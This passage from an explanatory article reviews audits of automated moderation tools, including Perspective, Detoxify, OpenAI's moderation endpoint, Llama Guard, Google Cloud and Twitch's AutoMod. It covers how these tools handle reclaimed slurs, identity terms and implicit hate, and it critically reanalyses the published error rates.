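Ghosh and colleagues then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Indian raters found no significant difference in offensiveness between the group of words that included "Muslim" and the group that barely changed Perspective's scores, which supports the view that the difference in Perspective's scores was an error. Nigerian raters found the corresponding group, which included "feminist", "Africans" and "maggot", more offensive than the researchers had expected. Without local raters, the researchers would have counted some of these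 scores as clear errors. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that middle-class and upper-caste people were over-represented among the Indian raters, so the ratings may not reflect views across India as a whole.

Removing the words from the training data did not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DistilBERT classifier on Civil Comments and chose 120 of the words their method had identified. The average BPSN AUC for comments with these words was 0.88. Deleting every training comment that contained one of the words lowered it to 0.86, and replacing the words with a placeholder had the same result. Further training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word raised it only to 0.90. They suspect that DistilBERT had already learned the associations during its earlier training on general text.

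## Tests on reclaimed slurs and on speech by members of the group

Members of a group can also get high toxicity scores because they use insults and slurs among themselves without hostility. *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness*, a study of drag queens' backstage talk, describes mock insults that the performers approve of because they build a thick skin for facing a hostile world. A tool that processes only the words may score such an exchange as abuse. The same applies to reclaimed slurs, and Perspective had already done badly on these in HateCheck's constructed sentences. Other audits have used real posts, and some have asked members of the group to judge them.

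### Drag queens and white nationalists

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers read the tweets and found conventionally offensive words that had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech, which Perspective had not detected.

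The ranking may reflect two different errors, with Perspective scoring mock insults too high and politely worded racism too low. The second would not be an error under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which concerns rude comments that drive people out of a discussion. Drag queens and white nationalists also write about different things, so the ranking alone can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from reclaimed words and how much from ordinary swearing. The researchers' reading of individual tweets is better evidence that Perspective scored them wrongly.

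### Posts about experiences of racism

Moderation tools can flag people who describe abuse, as well as people who joke with each other. Researchers reported in 2024 that five widely used moderation algorithms, including large language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. The posts came from a neighborhood-based social network.

Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts, so a tool that predicts readers' reactions might have been predicting them correctly. That would not help someone whose post describing racism is removed. A site also can't assume that its users' reports will correct the tool's mistakes.

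### Slurs in tweets by gender-queer authors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested reclaimed slurs. "Gender-queer" is their umbrella term for people whose gender falls outside social norms, including trans and non-binary people. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and picked out apparently harmless uses of slurs that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with gaps to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker". They then filled each gap with eight words, from "queer", which many people now accept, to the t-word for trans people.

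Six trans and non-binary annotators judged the sentences, with two annotators per sentence. They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% harmful if the author did not.

Part of this gap follows from the definition of harm in the annotators' instructions. It lists nine things that are harmful when an outsider does them, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, but only two that are harmful no matter who does them: making someone reasonably fear injury, and defending an oppressive system. Annotators who followed this definition closely would have labeled most sentences by group members as not harmful, whatever their own opinion.

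Dorn and colleagues then tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They report the worst results for 464 sentences whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group, for example by saying "some of us". Without further help, no model had a precision above 8% on these sentences. (Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.)

That sounds disastrous, but almost none of the 464 sentences were harmful to begin with. The shares of harmful sentences that the models caught are all multiples of one fifteenth, and the other published figures also fit a total of 15 harmful sentences. With so few to find, even a cautious tool would flag mostly harmless ones. The false positive rate is more informative, and it can be estimated from the same figures:

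| Model | Harmful sentences caught, out of 15 | Harmless sentences flagged, estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 19% |
| Mistral | 11 | 27% |
| Detoxify | 9 | 45% |
| LLaMA 2 | 13 | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 56% |

These rates are still high, and Detoxify's is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the tweets for their high Detoxify scores. Perspective's rate may be too high for a similar reason, since Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels.

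Dorn and colleagues also conclude that language models are particularly likely to misjudge harmless uses of slurs when the text shows that the author belongs to the group. Their figures don't establish this, because precision falls when harmful sentences are rarer. A tool that catches 90% of harmful sentences and flags half of the harmless ones has a precision of 25% if 15.5% of the sentences are harmful. If only 3% are harmful, its precision is about 5%, even though it still flags half of the harmless ones.

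There is better evidence that the models relied on keywords. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in the three language models' scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels.

Telling the language models that a member of the group had written the post raised the best F1 for such posts only from 0.36 to 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised GPT-3.5's F1 from about 0.30 to 0.47 and LLaMA 2's from 0.31 to 0.53, but Mistral did worse. All three are old models, so a current one might make better use of the same information.

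### Disagreement within the communities

Dorn and colleagues removed 88 sentences that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) argue in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, short for "if you know, you know", that such disagreement is itself a finding. They collected 300 texts, of which 100 contained the n-word, 100 the f-word for gay men and 100 the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and women researchers in AI. Six labeled the n-word texts, six the f-word texts and nine the b-word texts.

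The writers of the texts are unknown, and only 146 of the 300 came directly from Twitter. The rest came from existing datasets, mostly a collection built to improve hate speech detection. The corpus is therefore not a sample of what members of a community write, though it does record how they judge slurs.

Annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report each text as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author was an outsider. The table gives the share of "yes" answers and the average distance between Perspective's identity attack score for a text and the share of annotators who wanted that text reported.

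| Slur | Report if author in group | Report if outsider | Distance from Perspective, author in group | Distance from Perspective, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to the judgments about outsiders. It gave no text with that word a score below 0.40. One of its largest errors on the f-word was for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the word as British slang for a cigarette. Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post.

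The distances are only a rough guide, because they are calculated as if a score of 0.7 predicted that 70% of people would report the text, which is not what Jigsaw's scores mean. Any tool that gives high scores to slurs will also look closer to the judgments about outsiders, because annotators wanted more of the outsiders' texts reported.

Chance and colleagues found very little agreement among the annotators. They measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random labeling. Alpha on the question of whether a slur was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. No question about any of the slurs had an alpha above 0.33.

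Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest some reasons. A trans interviewee did not use the f-slur because they saw it as a word for gay men to reclaim. Another distinguished the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which Black speakers commonly reclaim, from the form ending in "-er", which more strongly signals malice.

But some of the disagreement probably comes from the task. The researchers gave the annotators no training, and some annotators said they could not imagine certain texts as reclaimed uses. Two people who would agree about a use of the n-word in a real conversation may well disagree when they see only a single line of text.

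### Nine systems and one majority vote

Chance and Chang used the 300 texts to test possible replacements for Perspective. They chose four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and paired each with a general language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on WildChat conversations. They included Perspective as the ninth system, counting an identity attack score above 0.7 as "derogatory". They compared each system's verdicts with the annotators' majority vote, which classed about 59% of the texts as reclaimed.

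Their main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a tool calls half of the texts reclaimed, it would agree with the majority on 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5, or 50%, of all the texts by chance. If it actually agrees on 60%, its kappa is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.2. A tool that calls every text derogatory agrees on 41% of them, the same as expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

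Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system, and the best result was 0.04, from Llama 3.1. Systems built for moderation had no consistent advantage over general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than its general-purpose counterpart, and Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 scored nearly the same.

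Chance and Chang argue that the systems put the greatest burden on Black users. They may be right, but the kappa values are weak evidence for this, because the annotators agreed with each other about reclaimed uses of the n-word no more than chance would predict. Even an excellent tool would have trouble matching a majority vote that might have gone the other way with six different annotators. Agreement among the annotators was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, as it was for the systems. Perspective gave every text containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, whatever the context, which is stronger evidence of over-flagging.

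Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. It nearly always classed the flagged texts as hate, and it assigned much the same categories to reclaimed and derogatory texts. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, so it fails by its own standard when it flags a friendly use of a reclaimed slur as hate.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed text, so its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses was 0. It also flagged nearly all of the derogatory texts. However, Chance and Chang counted a text as classified "derogatory" whenever WildGuard flagged it as a harmful request to a language model. Tweets are not such requests, so the result is mainly a reason not to use WildGuard on a forum.

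The results for OpenAI's endpoint are harder to trust. The audit says in one place that the endpoint returns scores, and in another that it responds to a prompt with a verdict and an explanation. OpenAI's guide describes only the "flagged" field, categories and scores. The written verdicts may have come from a general model such as GPT-4o, in which case the kappa and F1 listed for the endpoint do not measure its performance. The scores have a clearer origin. Many reclaimed texts got higher hate and harassment scores than the annotators' judgments would justify, while many derogatory uses of the b-word got hate scores near zero.

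The general models date from 2024. With 100 texts for each slur, small differences between systems mean little, and Chance and Chang advise against reading the results as precise estimates or a ranking.

### What a definition changed

Chance and Chang also tested whether a more detailed prompt would help. Their original prompt asked the general models whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The longer version defined both terms and told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model.

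The longer prompt added the definitions and also told the models to suppose that the author was in the group. The annotators' question had begun with the same supposition, so some of the improvement may have come from asking the models the same question as the annotators, rather than from the definitions.

The definitions changed the models' explanations. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, was not among the characteristic terms of the earlier explanations, but with that prompt it became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. The models used the vocabulary of the definitions but did not necessarily apply the definitions better.

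ShieldGemma returns a probability that a text breaks a policy, so Chance and Chang changed the policy instead. They added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, and F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Five invented texts can show how this could happen even if the model learned nothing about reclaimed slurs:

| Annotators' majority | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| derogatory | 0.80 | 0.70 |
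| reclaimed | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| derogatory | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| reclaimed | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| reclaimed | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The tool labels a text derogatory if the probability is above 0.5. Before the change, it recognises one of the three reclaimed texts, for an F1 of 0.5. Afterwards it recognises all three but also labels one derogatory text as reclaimed, and F1 is 0.86. The change lowers every probability by 0.1, so the order of the texts stays the same. The site could have got the same result by raising its threshold to 0.6.

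Such a shift raises F1 because F1 here measures how well a program finds reclaimed texts, which are the majority in this corpus. A program that labeled all 300 texts as reclaimed would catch no hate, yet its F1 would be 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's 0.64.

ShieldGemma's probabilities fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed texts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so Chance and Chang's description of the shift as uniform is not quite accurate. For the n-word the falls were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the probabilities fell further for derogatory texts. Most of the overall difference must therefore come from the f-word, where the new statement may have helped the model tell the two uses apart. Comparing AUC before and after the change would show whether it did, because a uniform shift leaves AUC unchanged.

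### Judging a text without knowing the speaker

A tool that scores only the text gives a sentence the same verdict whoever wrote it. The annotators' figures in the study by Dorn and colleagues imply that at least about two thirds of the sentences changed from harmless to harmful when the supposed author changed from a group member to an outsider. Such a tool must be wrong about one version of each of those sentences, however well it interprets language.

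Whether a tool should flag these posts then depends on who uses the site. Suppose a site's posts resemble those sentences, and members of the group write a share s of them. The harmful share is 0.155s + 0.824(1 − s), which falls below one half when s is more than about 48%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a tool with no other information should flag these posts on a site where most of the people using the slur are outsiders but not on a forum for drag performers, so the two sites need different thresholds.

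In more than half of the sentences, the annotators agreed that the wording revealed the author as a member of the group, and they considered only about 3% of those sentences harmful when written by a member. A tool that interpreted phrases like "some of us" as well as the annotators could recognize most of those sentences as harmless without any other information about the author. The share it could recognize as harmless would probably be lower in ordinary posts, because the researchers had looked for tweets in which non-binary users seemed to mean no harm.

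A site could also give the tool the speaker's identity, but it would have to ask its users or guess. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it would support surveillance. If the site asked, someone who wanted to post slurs could falsely claim to belong to the group. Even accurate information about membership would not be enough, because the annotators would still have reported between 24% and 41% of the texts, depending on the slur, if a member of the group had written them.

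Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only where the meaning does not depend on the speaker, and sending the rest to human reviewers. This makes sense if the reviewers can see the conversation. A reviewer who sees only the post has no more information than the annotators, who seldom agreed with each other.

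## Commercial services compared on the same texts

Audits that tested each moderation service on different texts are little help to a site choosing between services. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent the same English texts to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Content Moderator. They made about five million queries in three experiments between March and August 2024. They compared error rates, swapped identity terms, and estimated how much each word contributed to the services' mistakes.

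### Error rates on four datasets

The texts came from four datasets that other researchers had labeled. Civil Comments supplied long comments from news sites, and HateXplain supplied short posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts, many of which imply a stereotype without stating it. A language model wrote most of the sentences in ToxiGen, which focuses on implicit hate.

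Because the services return different categories, Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. Each table cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2%, 51.9% | 12.9%, 25.1% | 7.5%, 8.1% | 44.2%, 20.0% |
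| Google Cloud | 39.1%, 35.5% | 50.3%, 22.4% | 58.4%, 1.8% | 76.8%, 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4%, 63.9% | 32.0%, 42.0% | 20.4%, 28.1% | 61.2%, 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.3%, 56.0% (corrected) | 9.0%, 53.4% | 17.1%, 25.6% | 41.1%, 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2%, 75.4% | 21.8%, 55.0% | 3.3%, 20.9% | 42.3%, 20.6% |

On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost no harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Only Google Cloud caught more than half of the hateful texts, and it also flagged 39.1% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, all five services flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. Words such as "coward", "loser", "gay" and the n-word contributed heavily to these mistakes. Some of the flags may be correct under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because a post that calls someone a loser can be rude without being hateful.

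The published error rates for OpenAI on ToxiGen are almost certainly misprints. If half of the texts are hateful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Amazon's rates fit this formula, giving 70.45% against a published accuracy of 70.4%. The paper lists OpenAI's false positive rate as 5.6% and its false negative rate as 33.2%, which would make its accuracy 80.6%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. The team's 2024 pilot audit, *Watching the Watchers* by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, lists the rates as 33.2% and 56.0%, which do not fit either. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% fit both the accuracy and the published F1, so the later paper seems to have swapped the two rates and misplaced both decimal points. By the corrected rates, OpenAI's endpoint missed 56.0% of the hateful texts rather than 33.2%.

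The HateXplain figures contain a smaller inconsistency. Hartmann and colleagues say half of each dataset is hateful, but the accuracy and error rates for all five services agree only if about 59% of the HateXplain posts are hateful. The discrepancy affects the accuracy figures but not the error rates in the table.

Accuracy was highest on Civil Comments, at 92.2% for Amazon and 87.8% for Perspective. These figures probably overstate how well both services work in practice. Jigsaw published the dataset and has trained Perspective on it, and the pilot audit suggests that Amazon trained its service on it too. Hartmann and colleagues also used only comments on which all annotators had agreed, which excluded the borderline cases that cause much of the trouble on a real site.

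Despite Amazon's low error rates, nearly half of the comments its service flagged would be harmless on a news site where 8% of comments are toxic, the share in the full Civil Comments data. Of 1,000 comments, the service would correctly flag about 74 of the 80 toxic ones and wrongly flag 69 of the 920 harmless ones.

### Accuracy by group

Hartmann and colleagues then compared the services' results on texts about eight groups. They used pinned AUC, which is less misleading here than on ordinary comments because they had aimed for half of the texts about each group to be hateful. They report that the services were most accurate on texts about women, then those about Black people, and less accurate on texts about LGBTQ people, disabled people and Jews.

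Their own figures support only part of this ranking. The table shows pinned AUC averaged over the five services.

| Group | Civil Comments | ToxiGen | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Black people | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Jews | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The results for women are consistently good, but those for Black people are second from the bottom on both Civil Comments and HateXplain. The average for LGBTQ people is the lowest of all eight groups on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, but the highest of the six groups tested on HateXplain. An auditor who used only HateXplain would conclude that the services handle texts about LGBTQ people unusually well.

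Google Cloud accounts for most of the poor results for disabled people. Its pinned AUC for them was 0.45 on Civil Comments, while the other four services averaged 0.85, the same as for women. Some of the samples are also small, with only 202 texts about women from ToxiGen and 130 about Latino people from Civil Comments.

### Swapping identity terms

Differences between groups can arise because texts about one group are harder to judge, so Hartmann and colleagues also used counterfactual pairs. They matched 34 terms for marginalised groups with majority counterparts, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They built 25,738 pairs of sentences from Jigsaw's templates and another 9,190 pairs from HateXplain posts.

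The difference for each pair is the score of the counterpart sentence minus the score of the sentence about the marginalised group, so a negative difference means that the sentence about the marginalised group scored higher. The examples below use scores averaged over the five services.

| Sentence | Score | Counterpart | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | −0.06 |
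| Being LGBTQIA+ is fun | 0.31 | Being straight is fun | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 | Being White is fun | 0.33 | +0.02 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being White is fun | 0.33 | +0.12 |

The mean difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the wider LGBTQ+ label. A harmless sentence that scored 0.30 with "straight" would therefore score 0.54 with "gay", above a threshold of 0.5. The average for the wider label hides how large the difference is for "gay". Jigsaw's templates contain nine terms for LGBTQ people. If −0.05 is the average over those nine, "gay" accounts for more than half of the total difference, and the other eight terms average only about −0.03.

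Every service gave higher scores to terms for LGBTQ people than to their counterparts, in both constructed and real sentences. The differences for women and Black people were small, and terms for Latino people usually scored lower than their counterparts.

But a small difference doesn't always mean that a term has a low score. In the examples, the sentences with "Black" and "LGBTQIA+" both score 0.31. Their differences have opposite signs only because "Black" is compared with "White", which scores 0.33, and "LGBTQIA+" with "straight", which scores 0.25. Hartmann and colleagues interpret the results for Asian and Latino people as a bias in their favour, but this is partly because the services also react to the word "white".

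The results from real posts are less reliable than the number of pairs suggests. About 85% of the sentences are hateful, and swapping terms in hateful text often changes its meaning. Only about 124 (3%) of the 4,140 pairs from posts that mention Muslims are harmless, and there are about 11 harmless pairs for Latino people. The origin of the posts is also uncertain, because the pilot audit reports the same number of pairs but attributes them to another dataset, MegaSpeech.

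Amazon showed the largest differences overall, for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI showed the smallest. The services use different scales, which limits this comparison. A service that gives nearly all harmless texts a score close to 0 will show small differences, but these can still matter if its threshold is low.

### Which words contributed to the mistakes

For the last experiment, Hartmann and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the amount they add to the winnings, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. For text, the players are the words and the winnings are the score.

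Suppose a tool gives "gay choir" a score of 0.40. It returns 0.10 with both words masked, 0.50 with only "gay" visible, and 0.08 with only "choir" visible. If "gay" is revealed first, it adds 0.40 and "choir" then subtracts 0.10. If "choir" is revealed first, it subtracts 0.02 and "gay" then adds 0.32. Each word's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, which is 0.36 for "gay" and −0.06 for "choir". These add up to 0.30, the difference between the score of the full text and the score with both words masked.

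The method needs no access to the inside of a tool, but it takes a great many queries. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million combinations of visible and masked words, so programs estimate the values from a sample. Hartmann and colleagues analysed only the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain, and the requests to Perspective and Microsoft still took two weeks. They then merged similar words and averaged their values. These words contributed most when a service flagged a harmless ToxiGen text:

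| Service | Words with the highest average contribution |
|---|---|
| Amazon | "dumb", a swear word, "homosexuality", "caucasian", "rites" |
| Google Cloud | "weapon", "mormon", "drunk", "hindu", "bullying" |
| Microsoft | "dumb", "crap", "child", "breast", "holy" |
| OpenAI | "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim", "christians" |
| Perspective | "terrorist", the n-word, "queer", "black", "are" |

When the services missed hateful texts, positive or neutral words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had often lowered the score. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that all five services rely too heavily on identity terms. The word lists support this best for OpenAI. For Google Cloud, 26 of the top 50 words were also identity terms. The list for Perspective is much weaker evidence. Perspective flagged only about 47 of the harmless ToxiGen texts (1.2%), which may be why its list includes a word as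 ordinary as "are".

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by likely cause. The table shows the most relevant causes of false positives as shares of each service's total.

| Kind of text | Amazon | Google Cloud | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes hateful views or events | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
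| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Slur used without hate | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Researchers unsure, or judged it hateful | 13% | 20% | 11% | 23% | 24% |

These shares are not error rates. Perspective gave reclaimed slurs high toxicity scores in every audit that tested them directly, so its 0% here cannot mean that it handles them well. The researchers may have counted such texts as slurs used without hate, or the sample may have contained very few. The last row shows that up to a quarter of the supposed mistakes were not clear mistakes in the researchers' view.

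Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. This agrees with HateCheck, where Perspective did much better on neutral mentions than on counter-speech. But the researchers used the word contributions to decide on the cause of a mistake, so the classification is not independent of them. If a group's name was the only word that had raised the score of a neutral sentence, they attributed the mistake to the name.

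Of the hateful texts that the services missed, the researchers classed 19% to 28% as implicit hate. Another 8% to 15% referred to a group by an unusual name or a paraphrase that the service apparently did not recognise.

### Google Cloud's categories

Google Cloud's false positive rate on ToxiGen reached 99% for one group. Hartmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with 400 texts about Jews, half of them harmless. The service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. On HateXplain, Google Cloud's pinned AUC for texts about Jews was 0.31, worse than guessing.

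Hartmann and colleagues report that Google Cloud's over-flagging is most severe for texts about disabled people and Jews. A likely explanation is that some of its scores do not measure hate. Google Cloud returns scores for 16 categories, including "Religion & Belief", "Health", "Finance", "Politics" and "Firearms & Weapons", and the paper's appendix lists all 16 as hate speech categories. If Hartmann and colleagues included "Religion & Belief" when they took the highest score, almost any text about Jews would be flagged. Including "Health" would have the same effect on texts about disability.

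The other experiments fit this explanation. "Mormon", "hindu" and "weapon" were among the words that contributed most to Google Cloud's false positives on ToxiGen, and "tax" contributed most on HateXplain. Hartmann and colleagues were also puzzled that swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to Google Cloud's scores, although it flagged so many harmless texts about Muslims. This would make sense if the scores reflect religious subject matter, since both words would then score high.

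The pilot audit offers some evidence against this. It tested different combinations of categories and still found severe over-flagging, although it did not entirely rule out a mistake in the audit itself. Hartmann and colleagues urge Google to recalibrate the service. If the categories cause the over-flagging, customers could avoid much of it by ignoring those that only identify a subject.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) audited Perspective, Google Cloud, OpenAI's endpoint, a system from Anthropic and a hosted version of Llama Guard, and found a similar pattern. Harmless texts about disability tended to get flagged for self-harm or health, those about LGBTQ or straight people for sexual content, and those about non-Christian religions for hate or violence. A site that treats every flag alike would remove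 all of these texts, including many that it would keep if it acted only on flags for hate.

### Stories and scripts

Proebsting and colleagues were mainly interested in people who write with the help of AI, since developers now use moderation services to filter what language models produce. They used seven datasets, including two new ones about films and television, and sorted the texts by whether they concerned any of nine groups. Their measure of suppression is a ratio:

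suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

If a service flags 3% of harmless texts about disability and 2% of all harmless texts, the ratio is 1.5. Rates of 60% and 40% give the same ratio. This makes strict and lenient services comparable, but the ratio doesn't show how many texts they flag. It also understates the problem for groups mentioned in many of the texts, because those texts raise the overall rate too. If half of the harmless texts mention women, the ratio for women cannot exceed 2, even if the service flags none of the other harmless texts.

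The ratio was above 1 for seven of the nine groups, all except straight people and Christians, with slight variation between services. Since the seven groups include men and white people, prejudice against minorities cannot fully explain this. Texts that mention any group may describe conflict more often, and the services tended to flag violence in television plots even when it would be acceptable in a film for teenagers.

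Proebsting and colleagues also found that the services made fewer such mistakes on text meant for generative AI than on short posts by users. They measured errors only on harmless text, so their results cannot show whether a service with few false positives also missed more harmful text.

### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether different systems agree about the same hateful sentence when only the group changes. They combined 125 groups with two openings ("all" or "some"), a list of insults and optional calls for harm to produce 958,500 hateful sentences. Positive and neutral sentences brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

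The systems were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a similar endpoint from the French company Mistral, and four general language models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' averages was above 0.2. Two groups show how the pattern differs:

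| System | Average score, "woke people" | Average score, "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave insults against Christians nearly twice the score of the same insults against "woke people". OpenAI's definition of hate, as Chance and Chang quote it, lists characteristics such as religion and race but does not mention political views, so an endpoint that followed it should score these insults differently. Fasching and Lelkes, however, treat such differences as uneven protection. Perspective's definition of toxicity does not depend on the group, and its scores for the two groups differ by only 0.08.

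Differences between average scores also exaggerate the disagreement about what to flag. Fasching and Lelkes compared scores from the OpenAI and Mistral endpoints with their yes-or-no verdicts and inferred that OpenAI flags text at about 0.40 and Mistral at 0.629. OpenAI would therefore flag a sentence scored 0.5 as hateful, while Mistral would not. The general models had no fixed threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classified nearly every sentence with the most severe slurs as hateful, regardless of the score they gave it. Those scores were ratings they produced when asked, so a 0.5 from GPT-4o need not mean the same as a 0.5 from Perspective.

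Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's endpoint averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but many readers would consider praise for the Klan hateful. Perspective's score of 0.60 for positive sentences about "stupid people" can be explained by the insult in the group's name.

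The systems disagreed most about sentences that praise a group but name it with a slur. When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's endpoint scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. The audit cannot show which system is wrong because it has no human judgments of these sentences. Judgments of reclaimed slurs suggest that the answer would depend on the speaker. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes are comparing the systems' results with people's perceptions of hate speech.

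### Twitch's AutoMod

A service can also behave differently once a platform has built it into its own rules and settings, which outsiders can seldom test. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found a way to do this on Twitch, a live video site. Twitch gives streamers a tool called AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold back chat messages. The researchers opened channels nobody else could see, set the discrimination and slur filters to their strictest level, and posted more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. They ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025.

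| Dataset | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | 59% | 41% |
| SBIC | 81% | 9% |
| ToxiGen | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 81% of the hateful messages from SBIC. Doubtful labels can't easily explain this, because a message counted as hateful only if all annotators had found it offensive. On DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to fool classifiers, AutoMod blocked 41% of both the hateful and the harmless messages, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

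AutoMod seems to have relied mainly on slurs. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful comments that it had missed and replaced the group names with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110. It also ignored the rest of the conversation. When the researchers mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35 hateful messages as before.

Reliance on words would also explain why AutoMod blocked so many harmless uses of sensitive terms. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements containing them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such language when the intention is clear. These figures are close to a worst case, because every statement contained a phrase chosen for its sensitivity. AutoMod blocked only 2% of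 the harmless sentences in ToxiGen, few of which contain such phrases.

The results for particular groups again depended on the dataset. AutoMod missed 98% of the hate against people with mental disabilities in some of the data, but across all the data it caught more hate against them than against most other groups.

Shukla and colleagues also asked seven openly available language models to judge a set of comments using Twitch's guidelines. The models caught 72% to 86% of the hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24%. Their F1 scores, which also take false alarms into account, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.34 for AutoMod. Twitch may have used something simpler because live chat needs decisions almost at once, but the smallest of these models has only about 2 billion parameters and would not be slow.

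### Why the rankings differ

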